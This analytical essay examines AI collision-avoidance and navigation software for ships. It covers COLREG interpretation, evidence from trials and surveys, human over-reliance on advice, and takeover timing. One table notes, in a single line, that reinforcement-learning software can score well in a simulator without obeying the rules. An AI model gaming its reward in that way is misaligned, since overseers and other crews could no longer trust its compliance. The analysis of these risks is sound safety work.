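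The published results come mostly from the project's partners and consist of completed voyages. In a 2022 trial, a ship sailed through Tokyo Bay. About 500 ships pass through the bay each day, according to the shipping company NYK (2022), whose group took part in the trial. Another ship covered about 750 kilometres in more than 18 hours. These voyages show that the systems can do the work, but not how often they fail. Even 300 voyages without a collision would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate above about one collision per 100 voyages. Counts of close encounters and crew interventions would give more information about safety in less time. The foundation plans to share operating data with the government and IMO, and that data could provide these counts.

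South Korea's Avikus, part of the shipbuilder HD Hyundai, sells HiNAS Control for ordinary ships. The system detects other vessels, assesses the situation and manoeuvres to avoid collisions. In April 2026 the company announced that DNV had approved it for use on several types of ship and that orders had passed 500. The Korea Herald published the announcement as a press release, *HD Hyundai Avikus Spearheads Global Standards of Autonomous Navigation Support* (2026), which names no particular waters and gives no results from service. The release calls HiNAS a "support system" but does not specify whether an officer must approve each turn, a requirement that would make the system an advisor that also steers.

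HD Hyundai has a separate system for crewless naval vessels, which it demonstrated near Long Beach, California, with the US defence company Anduril. The trial lasted about three and a half hours and included responses to system failures, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. The results come from the companies' statement, and such a short trial off one port reveals little about how the system would perform over a year on a merchant ship.

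Robosys installed VOYAGER AI in 2025 on a 26-metre vessel that carries workers to offshore wind farms. The Dutch research institute MARIN later tested the software in simulation on 55 standard traffic scenarios from DNV, plus others with dense traffic and fishing boats. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* reports that MARIN obtained performance scores but does not give them, so the test is of little use to a buyer.

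ABB is developing an electronic lookout and automatic collision avoidance, but Tervo's unattended bridge is only a proposal. Norway's electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* began commercial voyages on a short coastal route in 2022 with a crew aboard, and its owner planned to remove the crew in stages.

### The engine room that engineers already leave

Many ships already leave one watch to automation. Engineers work in the engine room by day and leave it unattended at night. If a temperature or pressure crosses a set limit, an alarm sounds in the duty engineer's cabin, and if the engineer doesn't respond, the alarm calls others. A standby pump may start by itself, and a serious fault can make the engine slow down or stop.

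In *Smarter Ships*, Morgan (2026), a former marine engineer who started in the late 1970s, credits this change with better efficiency, a lighter workload and more time for planned maintenance. Engineers used to learn how a healthy pump vibrated and how overheating insulation smelled, and could find a fault before any instrument did, but now they tend to react to alarms. A fault that develops slowly or unusually may not trigger an alarm until it is too late. Engineers on highly automated ships can also hear dozens of alarms in a watch and begin to filter them out. Morgan wants engineers to keep spending time among the machinery.

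His article is one engineer's judgement and includes no accident figures, so it cannot show whether the losses outweighed the gains. But it suggests that an owner who automates navigation should have officers stand some full watches themselves. How far their skills would decline without those watches is a question for research on takeovers.

The engine-room precedent is helpful but limited. Engine-room machinery is fixed and its maker knows its normal temperatures and pressures, whereas other ships' crews can do things that no designer listed. Stopping an engine usually protects it, while stopping a ship may put it in another ship's path. A duty engineer can often start from the alarm that sounded, but an officer called to the bridge has to understand the whole traffic situation. Above all, the engineers never left the ship, so the engine room is a precedent for having an officer on call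 but not for a ship with nobody aboard.

### A breakdown in mid-ocean

The practical objection to crewless ships is more about engine breakdowns than about avoiding other ships. Torsten Pedersen of CMA CGM told The Maritime Executive that he doesn't expect to see them in his lifetime, except in trials, because "nobody will want to have a ship stuck in the Pacific Ocean" with no one on board. A crew can replace a burst fuel pipe in an afternoon, while an operator ashore can switch to another pump but can't repair the pipe.

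Designers can install duplicate machinery to guard against failures. Suppose a ship has two engines, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing on a crossing. If the failures are independent, both engines fail on one crossing in 2,500. But contaminated fuel can stop both at once. If that happens on one crossing in 1,000, the ship loses all power on about one crossing in 700, and a third engine on the same fuel would barely help. IMO asks designers to consider events that affect several systems at once, as well as single failures.

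The MASS Code also covers ships that have already stopped. IMO wants the emergency towing gear to work remotely or automatically where nobody can rig it quickly by other means, and the anchor should work the same way. But in mid-ocean the water is far too deep to anchor, and a tug coming from 1,500 miles away at 12 knots would take more than five days to arrive. A ship drifting at 1 knot would move about 125 miles in that time.

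Staying near land is a better answer. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* reports that in June 2026 the small crewless vessel *PIONEER* worked off Plymouth for more than 100 hours without anyone touching her, in waves above 2 metres. Operators ashore controlled her, so the trial tested the vessel's endurance, not an AI's decisions. She was never more than 20 miles out, so a tug at 12 knots could have reached her in under two hours. The small electric ships that SINTEF expects on Norwegian coastal routes would have the same advantage.

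On ocean routes, the owner can keep engineers aboard and still let the software choose the turns. The ship can also sail with fewer deck officers if its flag state agrees. The owner saves less on wages, and the ship must carry a master, because IMO requires one on board whenever a ship carries people.

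## Whether software can apply the collision rules

An AI decision-maker has to apply COLREG by itself. Supporters see this as a programming task, since the rules are short, public and the same for every ship. Sceptics reply that the rules were written for seafarers and depend on their judgement. Officers also get the rules wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 513 collisions that found breaches of COLREG to be the largest contributing factor. Software could therefore be useful without being perfect, but an owner needs to know what it will do where the rules leave a choice.

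### Terms without numbers

Rule 8 calls for action in "ample time" and with regard for good seamanship, and a program needs a number or a condition in place of each phrase. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022), a report on simulator trials at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, explains that Wärtsilä's AIM leaves part of this to the user. The officer enters a minimum CPA and the TCPA at which suggestions should begin. The longer the TCPA setting, the earlier the advice comes and the smaller the suggested turn, so two ships with identical software can apply Rule 8 differently.

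Programmers could base the software's timing and passing distances on what ships do. Weber and colleagues cite a study of 13 days of Norwegian AIS data, in which ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point of approach and passed about 0.6 mile apart. But the figures varied widely, and an average cannot show what was safe for a particular ship.

Any fixed threshold also makes the required action change abruptly. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which translates the rules into formal logic, defines a head-on encounter as one in which the other ship approaches within 10° of own ship's bow. At 9° both ships must turn to starboard, while at 11° one of them must stand on. Under Rule 14, a crew in doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on, so the program needs another number for how much uncertainty counts as doubt. Zhang and colleagues describe fuzzy logic, which combines distance,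 speed and manoeuvrability into grades such as "slightly adjust" and "strongly avoid". This makes the change more gradual, but somebody still has to choose where each grade begins.

Good seamanship is harder to define. The Chalmers navigators all claimed to know what it was, and all said an algorithm could not have it. Their agreement is weak evidence about algorithms, because each navigator defined good seamanship differently.

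Programmers can code part of Rule 2 by ranking collision avoidance above every other rule, so that the software may break another rule to prevent a collision. This covers the last minutes of an encounter, but not the "special circumstances" the software should look for earlier, which the rule does not list.

Rule 17 leaves whoever controls the stand-on ship to judge when the other ship has failed to act. If software on the stand-on ship in the crossing sets that point at a time to closest point of approach (TCPA) of 12 minutes, it may manoeuvre even though the other ship's officer was about to turn at 11. If it waits until 6 minutes, it will misjudge fewer officers who turn late, but the ship will have less room to manoeuvre. A 60° turn to starboard would clear the give-way ship by 1.5 miles at 12 minutes but by only 0.7 mile at 6.

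### Two duties that conflict

COLREG assigns give-way and stand-on duties between pairs of ships, and does not rank a duty to one ship against a duty to another. Suppose the ship to starboard in the crossing is a tanker. Own ship is steering north at 15 knots and must give way to her. A coaster is also 5.5 miles away on the port bow (bearing 310°), steering 060° at 12 knots. If nobody manoeuvres, the coaster and own ship will pass about 0.1 mile apart in 24 minutes. The coaster has own ship on her starboard side, so the coaster must give way and own ship must keep her course and speed. The tanker and the coaster will pass 1.3 miles apart and need not manoeuvre for each other.

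Own ship cannot both give way to the tanker, which requires turning or slowing down, and stand on for the coaster, which requires keeping its course and speed.

One programmer might rank giving way above standing on, so the software turns to 030° at once. Another might rank the duties equally and let the software stand on for as long as a turn of 45° or less will still clear the tanker by 1.4 miles, so it holds its course for six minutes and then steers 045°. Both choices are reasonable, because the immediate turn is the early action that Rule 16 requires, and the delay gives the coaster's officer six minutes to plan around a steady ship, which is the purpose of Rule 17. A program with a heavy penalty for leaving the planned track might instead slow to 8 knots.

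| Own ship's action | CPA with the tanker | CPA with the coaster if she holds her course | CPA with the coaster if she turns 40° to starboard at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers 030° at once | 1.4 miles | 2.5 miles | 3.1 miles |
| Stands on for six minutes, then steers 045° | 1.4 miles | 3.3 miles | 2.8 miles |
| Slows to 8 knots at once | 1.6 miles | 2.7 miles | Under 0.1 mile |

These figures ignore the time a ship takes to turn or slow down. Slowing looks as good as turning if the coaster holds her course and speed, but her duty is to give way. If her officer sees own ship making 15 knots and turns 40° to pass 1.5 miles behind, and own ship slows at the same moment, the two ships will be almost on a collision course. That leaves about 21 minutes to notice the danger, but a reduction in speed is harder to see than a turn.

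Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar conflict in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. In their "triangle", each of three ships must give way to one ship and stand on for the other. With 41 possible tracks per ship, there are nearly 69,000 combinations. In 102 of them, no ship could meet her legal duties better by changing only her own track. When the researchers added each ship's preference for a short, fast route, 17 combinations remained. In the one their software selected, all three ships turned to starboard and broke their stand-on duties.

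Lercher and colleagues note that many existing programs rank giving way first, although COLREG does not require it. IMO could remove some of the doubt by making that ranking law. Until then, two ships may carry software with different rankings without either program being wrong.

AIM also drops the stand-on duty when it conflicts with a duty to give way. The Chalmers navigators tended to plan the same kind of manoeuvre but to make it later, once they could see whether the situation was developing as they expected. In effect, they behaved like the program that waits six minutes.

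Even identical software can give two ships incompatible advice. In one Chalmers scenario, *Alpha* was overtaking *Charlie* and meeting *Bravo* head-on, with land to the east of all three. AIM's first suggestion to *Alpha* was to turn to port, away from the land and around *Charlie*. Its first suggestion to *Bravo* was to turn to starboard, as Rule 14 requires. Both turns led towards the same side, which might have created a new crossing encounter. *Alpha* and *Bravo* were still 12 miles apart, so one can argue that the rules did not yet apply and that *Alpha*'s turn was good seamanship. COLREG does not specify the distance at which the rules begin to apply.

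### Radio, local knowledge and other people's plans

Two officers may agree by radio to pass on a particular side. Software that receives only radar, AIS and camera data will not detect the agreement and may classify the manoeuvre as a breach. On a crewed ship, someone could enter the agreement by hand. This gap matters less than it seems, because official guidance warns against using radio to avoid collisions. Weber and colleagues point out that investigators often find such conversations took place shortly before a collision, and the navigators in their trials hardly used the radio.

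Software's lack of local knowledge may be a bigger problem. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* quotes the British sailing directions for Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast where strong winds raise steep, breaking seas, especially on the outgoing tide. A turn could comply with COLREG, stay in deep water and still take a small ship into those waves. Programmers can include a published warning like this one, but they are less likely to find out what Porathe's great-grandfather knew, which was that reflected waves cancelled out near a cliff on the Swedish coast and left smooth water 40 to 50 metres from the rock.

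Custom can conflict with the rules. The tracks from the *Alpha* scenario suggest that most navigators expected *Bravo* to turn far enough to starboard to leave room for *Alpha* to overtake *Charlie*. Weber and colleagues say this might be considered a violation of COLREG and ask whether it should be programmed into software. A program that learned from recordings of real traffic would pick up such habits, including the bad ones, but one that ignored them would sometimes surprise nearby officers.

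Officers are not especially good at reading each other's intentions either. The 19 participants at Chalmers, seven of them final-year students, predicted the other ships' manoeuvres correctly or nearly so in only 62 per cent of cases. They still kept to their own plans in 88 per cent of runs, though they adjusted them in about a third of those runs. They were good at adapting to surprises, and Weber and colleagues find it hard to imagine how algorithms could do this in confined waters. Planning software that recalculates every few seconds already adapts in one sense, but this can produce a string of small corrections, which ships should avoid under Rule 8.

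The trials also provide some evidence that software can apply the rules. AIM's first suggestion matched the navigators' own plans in 73 per cent of cases, counting as a match any manoeuvre of the same type that they would have made later. In one scenario some participants mistook a crossing for an overtaking, while AIM classified it strictly by the geometry. These results come from three scenarios in calm weather and good visibility, and agreement between AIM and an officer does not prove that either was right.

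### Four ways to represent the rules

| Method | Form the rules take | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Conditions, such as a sector that defines "head-on" | Two conditions conflict, or none fits |
| Optimisation | Limits or penalties in a calculation that compares manoeuvres | The weights favour a poor compromise, or nothing meets every limit |
| Reinforcement learning | Points won and lost during practice in a simulator | The software scores well without obeying the rules, or meets conditions it never practised |
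| Language model | Text that the model has learned or looks up | The answer is fluent but applies the wrong rule, or none |

Fixed rules are the easiest to inspect. Lercher and colleagues combine them with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In seven simulated encounters with two to four ships, none of the selected solutions involved a collision, and the software could trace every broken rule to a conflict with another duty that COLREG ranks higher or does not rank. An investigator would find that record useful. However, each ship had to commit to a complete track before the encounter began, and the ships exchanged proposals by data link, neither of which conventional ships do.

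Optimisation, as in the advisor's ranking of turns by their penalties, can handle more possibilities. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision, with a margin for errors in the other ship's measured position and speed. COLREG determines on which side own ship must pass. The program then picks the permitted velocity closest to the one originally planned, or stops the ship if none is left. The researchers, from Texas A&M University and the classification society ABS, report safe and compliant manoeuvres in simulated encounters with several ships. Stopping is the weak point, because a large ship takes a long time to stop and other ships may expect it to keep its course and speed.

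*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) describes a planner that predicts how the other vessel will respond. In experiments with two vessels, the planner handled ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without a collision or a rule violation. Both vessels ran the planner, so each was predicting a vessel that behaved much like itself.

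In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn the most points. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that earned points for progress towards a destination, lost points for collisions and was blocked from taking any heading that would soon cause one. The paper compares this system with one that earned points for complying with COLREG and a simple controller that avoided collisions by geometry alone. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which each reached its destination.

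| System | Coastal scenario | Port scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| Learning with points for COLREG | 83% | 77% |
| Geometric controller | 70% | 67% |

The percentages for the two learning systems are consistent with 30 runs per scenario. If so, Sim2Sea's lead over the COLREG-trained system would be only three or four runs, which could be chance. More importantly, Cui and colleagues did not report how often any of the systems obeyed the rules. The moving obstacles followed preset routes and never reacted, so the test could not show whether another crew would have understood Sim2Sea's manoeuvres.

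Cui and colleagues then tested the software at sea on a 17-ton vessel at 10 knots, with an operator aboard who could take control. The coastline and fixed obstacles were simulated, but the ships the software detected by AIS were real. The full system reached its destination without a collision. A version trained without random variations in currents and sensor errors kept swinging from side to side, and one without a memory of recent movements steered erratically and collided.

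Language models work directly with the text of the rules. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) presents a model further trained to recommend COLREG-compliant manoeuvres. *WaterVideoQA* (2026) gives an example of why adapting a general-purpose model matters. Asked what to do about a boat directly ahead, a general-purpose model answered that own vessel should slow down and wait. A system that first looked up Rule 14 answered that she should turn to starboard. The system quoted the rule correctly, but Rule 14 applies only between power-driven vessels, and the system had identified the other craft only as a boat with a person in it. If that was a rowing boat, the rule did not apply.

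### What a clean record proves

Suppose software fails in a fraction p of encounters. Its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even with a perfect record, p could still be as high as the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Twenty clean encounters, as in the two-vessel experiments, could still occur with a failure rate as high as about 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters if the software never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

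If a ship has five encounters a day that call for a decision under the rules, 20 ships would take ten months to collect 30,000 encounters, which is feasible for a large owner. But at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 1,000 such ships would still have a failure every two days. Most failures would not cause a collision, because the other crew would usually compensate.

Simulation is much quicker, but the formula assumes that encounters are independent and representative. Testing 30,000 variations of 30 basic situations will not reveal a fault that appears only in a different situation. Simulated ships also tend to behave as their programmers expect, and some tests give the software the exact position of every vessel, which leaves out the detection errors of cameras and radar.

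Suppose the software completes 30,000 simulated runs without a failure, which establishes a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for the kinds of encounter in the simulator, but 1 per cent of real encounters are of other kinds. If the software failed in all of those, its overall failure rate would be about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher. To show that such encounters make up less than 1 in 10,000, the tester would need a sample of about 30,000 real encounters. Simulation can therefore reveal faults cheaply, including in encounters too dangerous to stage at sea, but it cannot by itself prove that failures are rare.

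If a software update changes how the program chooses manoeuvres, the record of earlier encounters describes a different system, and the owner has to show why those encounters should still count.

### A fair comparison with officers

Supporters can conclude that software already applies the main rules more consistently than people do in encounters between two ships, and that it can record why it broke a rule. They can add that the rules' ambiguity is no special objection to software, since officers have to interpret the same words. Sceptics can conclude that the successes come from small or simplified tests and that the difficult cases remain unsolved. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) lists interpreting COLREG and turning it into algorithms among the continuing challenges. SINTEF would require an AI system to show that it can handle any situation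 it may meet.

SINTEF's standard is too strict, because no officer could meet it. The supporters' case is also incomplete, because they cannot say that software is better than officers without knowing how often officers fail per encounter. Accident reports cannot provide that rate, because they leave out the encounters that went well.

To compare the software with officers fairly, researchers would run it silently on crewed ships and record what it would have done in each encounter while the officer navigated. Experienced masters would then judge both manoeuvres without knowing which was the officer's. The sample should include night, fog, fishing fleets and meetings of three or more ships, in the proportions in which they occur at sea. The comparison could not show how other ships would have reacted to the software's manoeuvres, but researchers could replay the closest cases in a simulator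 with officers on every bridge, as at Chalmers.

Whether such a study is practical depends on which failures researchers count. If officers made a serious error in 1 encounter in 1,000 and software halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 encounters handled by officers and another 47,000 handled by software to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they counted a milder failure that officers commit in 1 encounter in 20, such as passing needlessly close, about 900 in each group would be enough. An owner could collect those within months, though researchers would still have to show that the milder failures predict the serious ones.

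## Whether officers keep their judgement and can take over

Any comparison between software and officers assumes that the officers stay as good as they were before they had the software. All three AI roles depend on that to some extent. An officer with an AI observer still has to choose the manoeuvre, an officer with an AI advisor has to spot a bad proposal, and an officer supervising an AI decision-maker has to take control when it fails.

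Officers who work with AI might let its advice replace their own judgement. After hours of supervising it, they might also know too little about the surrounding traffic to take over in time.

### What advice changed at Chalmers

In the Chalmers trials, the 19 navigators worked three at a time, each in charge of one ship in the same simulated traffic. They had AIM in some runs and only ordinary instruments in others, and nobody did the same scenario both with and without AIM. Before each run, the navigators stated how they planned to manoeuvre. Weber and colleagues then compared these plans with the ships' tracks.

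Most navigators kept to their plans, at least in outline. The researchers judged that AIM had probably influenced the navigator in 11 of the 29 runs that used it, possibly in 2 and not in 16. They counted influence as probable when the navigator did what AIM suggested instead of what he had planned. No more than seven runs in the whole trial departed from the plan completely, so in at least four of those 11 runs the navigator only adjusted his plan.

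Advice therefore seems to have changed what navigators did in more than a third of the runs that offered it. The true share could be higher, because participants could look at AIM before stating a plan, and anyone who adopted its suggestion at that point would appear to have followed their own plan. It could also be lower, because navigators had to react to two other human crews and might have chosen the same manoeuvre without advice. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance. The researchers compared plans, suggestions and tracks but did not assess the safety of the outcome, so the influence of the advice was not necessarily harmful.

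In the interviews, navigators said they liked AIM when its suggestions matched their own thinking, and one called it his "buddy". If its suggestions differed from their thinking early in a scenario, they tended to dismiss it, sometimes as potentially dangerous. If the early suggestions matched, they were more tolerant of later ones that did not. This could lead to over-reliance, because an officer who has agreed with the system in ten easy encounters may check its proposal less carefully in a difficult one.

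AIM also confused some navigators whose ships had to stand on. It proposed keeping course and speed for at least 15 minutes, then manoeuvring if the give-way ships had still done nothing. Some participants did not see why a stand-on ship should receive a suggestion at all. A tired officer might make the later turn too soon, so the display should show that the turn applies only if the give-way ships have not acted.

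Participants said they would use AIM less in busy traffic, where they preferred to look out of the windows and use the radar, and more in quiet periods to plan ahead. If officers do this in practice, AIM's advice will have less effect in crowded waters, whether it is right or wrong.

### Trust in the Antwerp survey

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports an online survey of seafarers and students, run through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Between December 2025 and April 2026, 166 people opened the survey and 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They saw still pictures of a simple encounter, then of a crowded one with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. For each encounter, they described what they would do, then saw the AI assistant's decision and the reasons for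 it.

Trust in the assistant did not differ measurably between the two scenarios (p = 0.936, where the usual threshold is below 0.05). Few respondents said they changed their plans. The median answer to "I changed what I intended to do" was 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

These answers are weak evidence of independent judgement. The assistant was always right and the respondents' own assessments mostly matched the expected ones, so they seldom had a reason to change their plans. They also had no reason to trust the assistant less in the crowded scenario, since it made no mistakes there.

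The survey is more useful for testing the belief that older seafarers resist new technology. Trust did not differ significantly with age or sea experience. However, the difference between age groups came close to significance in the crowded scenario (p = 0.062), and some groups had only ten people, so a larger survey might find a significant difference.

In their comments, respondents disagreed about how advice would affect young officers. One expected it to give them confidence in making the safest decision, while another feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". Both effects could occur in the same officer, since checking less can make an officer more confident.

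### Experiments with wrong advice

To find out whether people keep their judgement, researchers have to give them bad advice and see whether they reject it. Pharmer and colleagues did this in their two experiments with psychology students, who knew that the advisor was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 4 of 32 turns | 8 of 32 turns |
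| How often students followed right advice | 72% | 75% |
| How often students followed wrong advice | 68% | 57% |
| Right turns the average student rejected | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Wrong turns the average student rejected | 1.3 | 3.5 |

The last two rows follow from the first three. The 57 per cent comes from the paper's text, while its results table gives 46 per cent for wrong advice to turn left and 54 per cent for wrong advice to turn right.

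In the first experiment, students could barely distinguish good advice from bad. They were not especially obedient, and they rejected about six right recommendations for every wrong one, so they would have chosen the better turn more often by accepting everything. Training officers to be more sceptical would not be enough, because they might reject more good advice as well as more bad. The gap between compliance with good advice and compliance with bad advice is a better measure of judgement. It was only 4 percentage points in the first experiment and nearly 20 in the second.

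The gap may have widened because students met twice as many errors and learned to look for them. But the researchers also concentrated the errors in the harder problems, where students followed the advisor less often anyway.

A "wrong" turn was the one with the worse total score for distance, efficiency and the collision rules, and it was not always dangerous. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed farther from the other ship, on average, than those who rejected it. The experiments show how well people tell better advice from worse in eight seconds, but not how often bad advice would cause a collision.

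Stated trust only weakly predicted behaviour. In the first experiment, the correlation between students' trust and compliance was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. Officers who report moderate trust in a survey, as in Antwerp, might still follow nearly everything the system proposes.

Students lack officers' professional training, but such training does not fully protect people from bad advice. In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

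Wrong advice would probably be rarer at sea than in these experiments, and so harder to catch. If an advisor is wrong once in 100 encounters and an officer has five encounters a day, the officer sees a bad proposal about every 20 days. A realistic test would give deck officers good advice for several simulated watches, then propose a turn towards a boat that the software has not detected.

### A position error that lasted 34 hours

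Officers relied too much on screens long before AI. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about 10 miles from Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston. The cable to its satellite-positioning antenna had come loose soon after departure. The receiver sounded a brief alarm, began estimating the position from heading and speed, and marked the change only with small letters on its display. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. Over about 34 hours, wind and current carried the ship about 17 miles off its route.

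The error grew by half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone on the bridge to feel, but the officers had other ways to find it. A second radio-navigation receiver on the bridge was still working, and they did not compare it with the first. Near the end, one officer mistook a buoy on the radar for the one he was expecting, and another told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, along with the company's training and the design of the bridge system.

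The officers interpreted new evidence to fit the position on the screen. An AI observer that compared radar and camera images with the chart might have caught the error, as long as it did not get its position from the same faulty receiver.

British and Danish accident investigators found in a 2021 study of electronic charts that officers were reluctant to use alarm functions, which are the usual remedy for errors that people miss.

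Officers can have good reasons for this reluctance. Suppose an officer wants a warning in water shallower than 12 metres, but the chart has depth contours only at 10 and 20 metres. The system uses the 20-metre contour and raises alarms in water that is deep enough. On a long coastal passage this may happen repeatedly, until the officer silences the alarm or changes the setting to stop it going off.

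The number of alarms makes this worse. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* describes one cruise ship's departure, when the ship's systems recorded 106 alarms. Researchers on the bridge observed 42, and the watchkeeper silenced 34 of those as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The other 64 went unnoticed because several alarms sounded together, or because the watchkeeper had silenced an alarm without acknowledging it, which kept it from sounding again. This was only one ship, and a departure is busier than an ocean watch. Still, an officer could easily miss an alert to take over among so many others.

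The same officer can therefore trust the position display too much and the alarms too little.

### The four steps of a takeover

To take over from an AI decision-maker, the officer has to notice that something is wrong, understand the traffic, decide on a manoeuvre and carry it out. A remedy for one step may not help with the next. For example, a louder alarm helps the officer notice a problem but not work out what to do about it.

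**Noticing** a problem is easier if the software detects it and signals that it needs help. Some researchers call this a handover and reserve "takeover" for cases in which a person has to detect the problem unaided. The *Royal Majesty* needed a takeover in this sense. So would a ship whose software has mistaken a fishing boat for a wave, because the mistake would not trigger an alarm. Failures to notice are common even without AI. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload*, Müller-Plath cites an analysis that linked 71 per cent of the human errors in accident reports to problems with situational awareness. In most of these cases, people had failed to perceive something.

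Officers usually take longer to understand a problem than to notice it. IMO's watchkeeping standards allow for this when one officer relieves another. The new officer may not take over until their eyes have adjusted to the dark, and if a manoeuvre to avoid a hazard is under way, the officer on watch must finish it first. An officer who takes over from failing software may have to do so in the middle of an encounter, straight from a lit cabin, with no colleague to explain what has happened.

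**Deciding** can be quick in a simple crossing, but the officer also has to work out what the software was doing. If the software has already turned the ship to 030°, an officer who steers north again too soon will lose most of the clearance from the other ship.

**Acting** can fail if the officer presses the wrong button or wrongly believes that the software has stopped controlling the rudder. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on using AI to recognise hazards and choose safe responses, describes a prototype shore control centre that shows operators which mode the ship is in and who has authority over it. A ship's bridge needs the same information next to the helm.

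### How long a takeover takes

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) used expert knowledge to estimate how long an operator needs to take control of an ocean-going merchant ship safely. According to the summary in *Foundation models on the bridge*, an operator can take minutes to respond and regain awareness, including the walk to the controls, and the time available in a hazardous situation is also several minutes. The estimates vary widely.

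If officers need about as much time to take over as they have, many takeovers will succeed but a substantial share will come too late. Experts may also underestimate the time needed, because it is hard to imagine how one would react after three dull hours.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) observed interventions in a simulator, where 32 navigators and video gamers supervised autonomous ships remotely. The researchers varied how long participants had monitored passively (5 or 30 minutes), how many vessels they watched (one or three), how long they had to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had decision support. Each participant first responded to a request from the automation and later had to detect a critical event unaided.

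*Foundation models on the bridge* reports that the time available affected how well people took over, and that they did worse without decision support. This suggests that an AI advisor could help an officer who has to take over from an AI decision-maker. But if both systems use the same cameras and detection software, the advisor will also miss a fishing boat that the decision-maker missed.

These were last-minute emergencies. At 15 knots a ship covers only about 150 metres in 20 seconds and 460 in 60. The crossing allows much more time, but an officer at sea may have been supervising for far longer than half an hour. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, because it tested five factors with 32 people and each comparison was between groups of about 16.

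### The crossing as a time budget

In the crossing, every minute of delay reduces the passing distance. If own ship eventually turns 40° to starboard, the CPA in miles is

CPA ≈ 1.96 − 0.123 × delay in minutes

| Delay before a 40° turn | Distance between the ships when the turn begins | CPA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 miles | 2.0 miles |
| 5 minutes | 4.3 miles | 1.3 miles |
| 10 minutes | 2.6 miles | 0.7 mile |
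| 14 minutes | 1.2 miles | 0.2 mile |

An officer who wants to pass at least a mile clear therefore has just under eight minutes for the whole takeover. The next table divides the time for an officer on the bridge and for one asleep in a cabin. The durations are assumptions, chosen to fit estimates of several minutes.

| Step | Officer on the bridge, doing paperwork | Officer asleep in a cabin |
|---|---|---|
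| Notices the alert | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| Reaches the controls | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Understands the traffic | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decides | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Orders the turn, and the ship responds | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| **Total** | **6 minutes** | **11 minutes** |
| CPA if the alert comes at 6 miles | 1.2 miles | 0.6 mile |
| CPA if the alert comes six minutes later | 0.5 mile | Too late for this turn |

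The timing of the alert matters as much as where the officer is. An officer who gets a late alert on the bridge does slightly worse than one who gets an early alert in bed. In the last case, the officer would be ready after 17 minutes, when the ships would be less than 0.3 miles apart.

The average takeover time can look safe even when some takeovers are dangerously slow. Suppose half of all takeovers finish within four minutes and 19 out of 20 within twelve. If the times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, the average is five minutes. A five-minute takeover would leave 1.3 miles, but about one takeover in six would leave less than a mile, and one in 20 less than half a mile.

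An officer who acts late can turn more sharply. After ten minutes, a 90° turn would still give a CPA of 1.7 miles if the ship could make it instantly. But a real ship needs time and sea room to turn, and the officer has to know what lies to starboard. Someone who has just reached the bridge is the least likely to know about the fishing boat there.

The software could also give the officer more time by slowing the ship. If the ship slows to 8 knots as soon as the software requests help, the CPA is 1.6 miles even if nobody comes. *Foundation models on the bridge* recommends this kind of safe interim action while the operator regains awareness. This works only if the software detects that it needs help, and slowing down can create a new danger if another ship is already turning to pass behind it.

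### What the MASS Code expects of officers

IMO's MASS Code relies on people to take over. They should "always be able and prepared" to do so (paragraph 8.7.2), have ample time (8.7.4) and stay attentive (14.3).

An officer asleep in a cabin is not "always" prepared in the ordinary sense, and may not be able to act for ten minutes. A shipowner could argue that the officer is prepared if the alert always comes early enough. That is reasonable in an empty ocean, where the software can detect trouble well in advance. But an unlit boat half a mile ahead is only two minutes away, which is too little time even for an officer doing paperwork on the bridge. In waters where that can happen, the owner should not count a person who has stopped watching as the backup.

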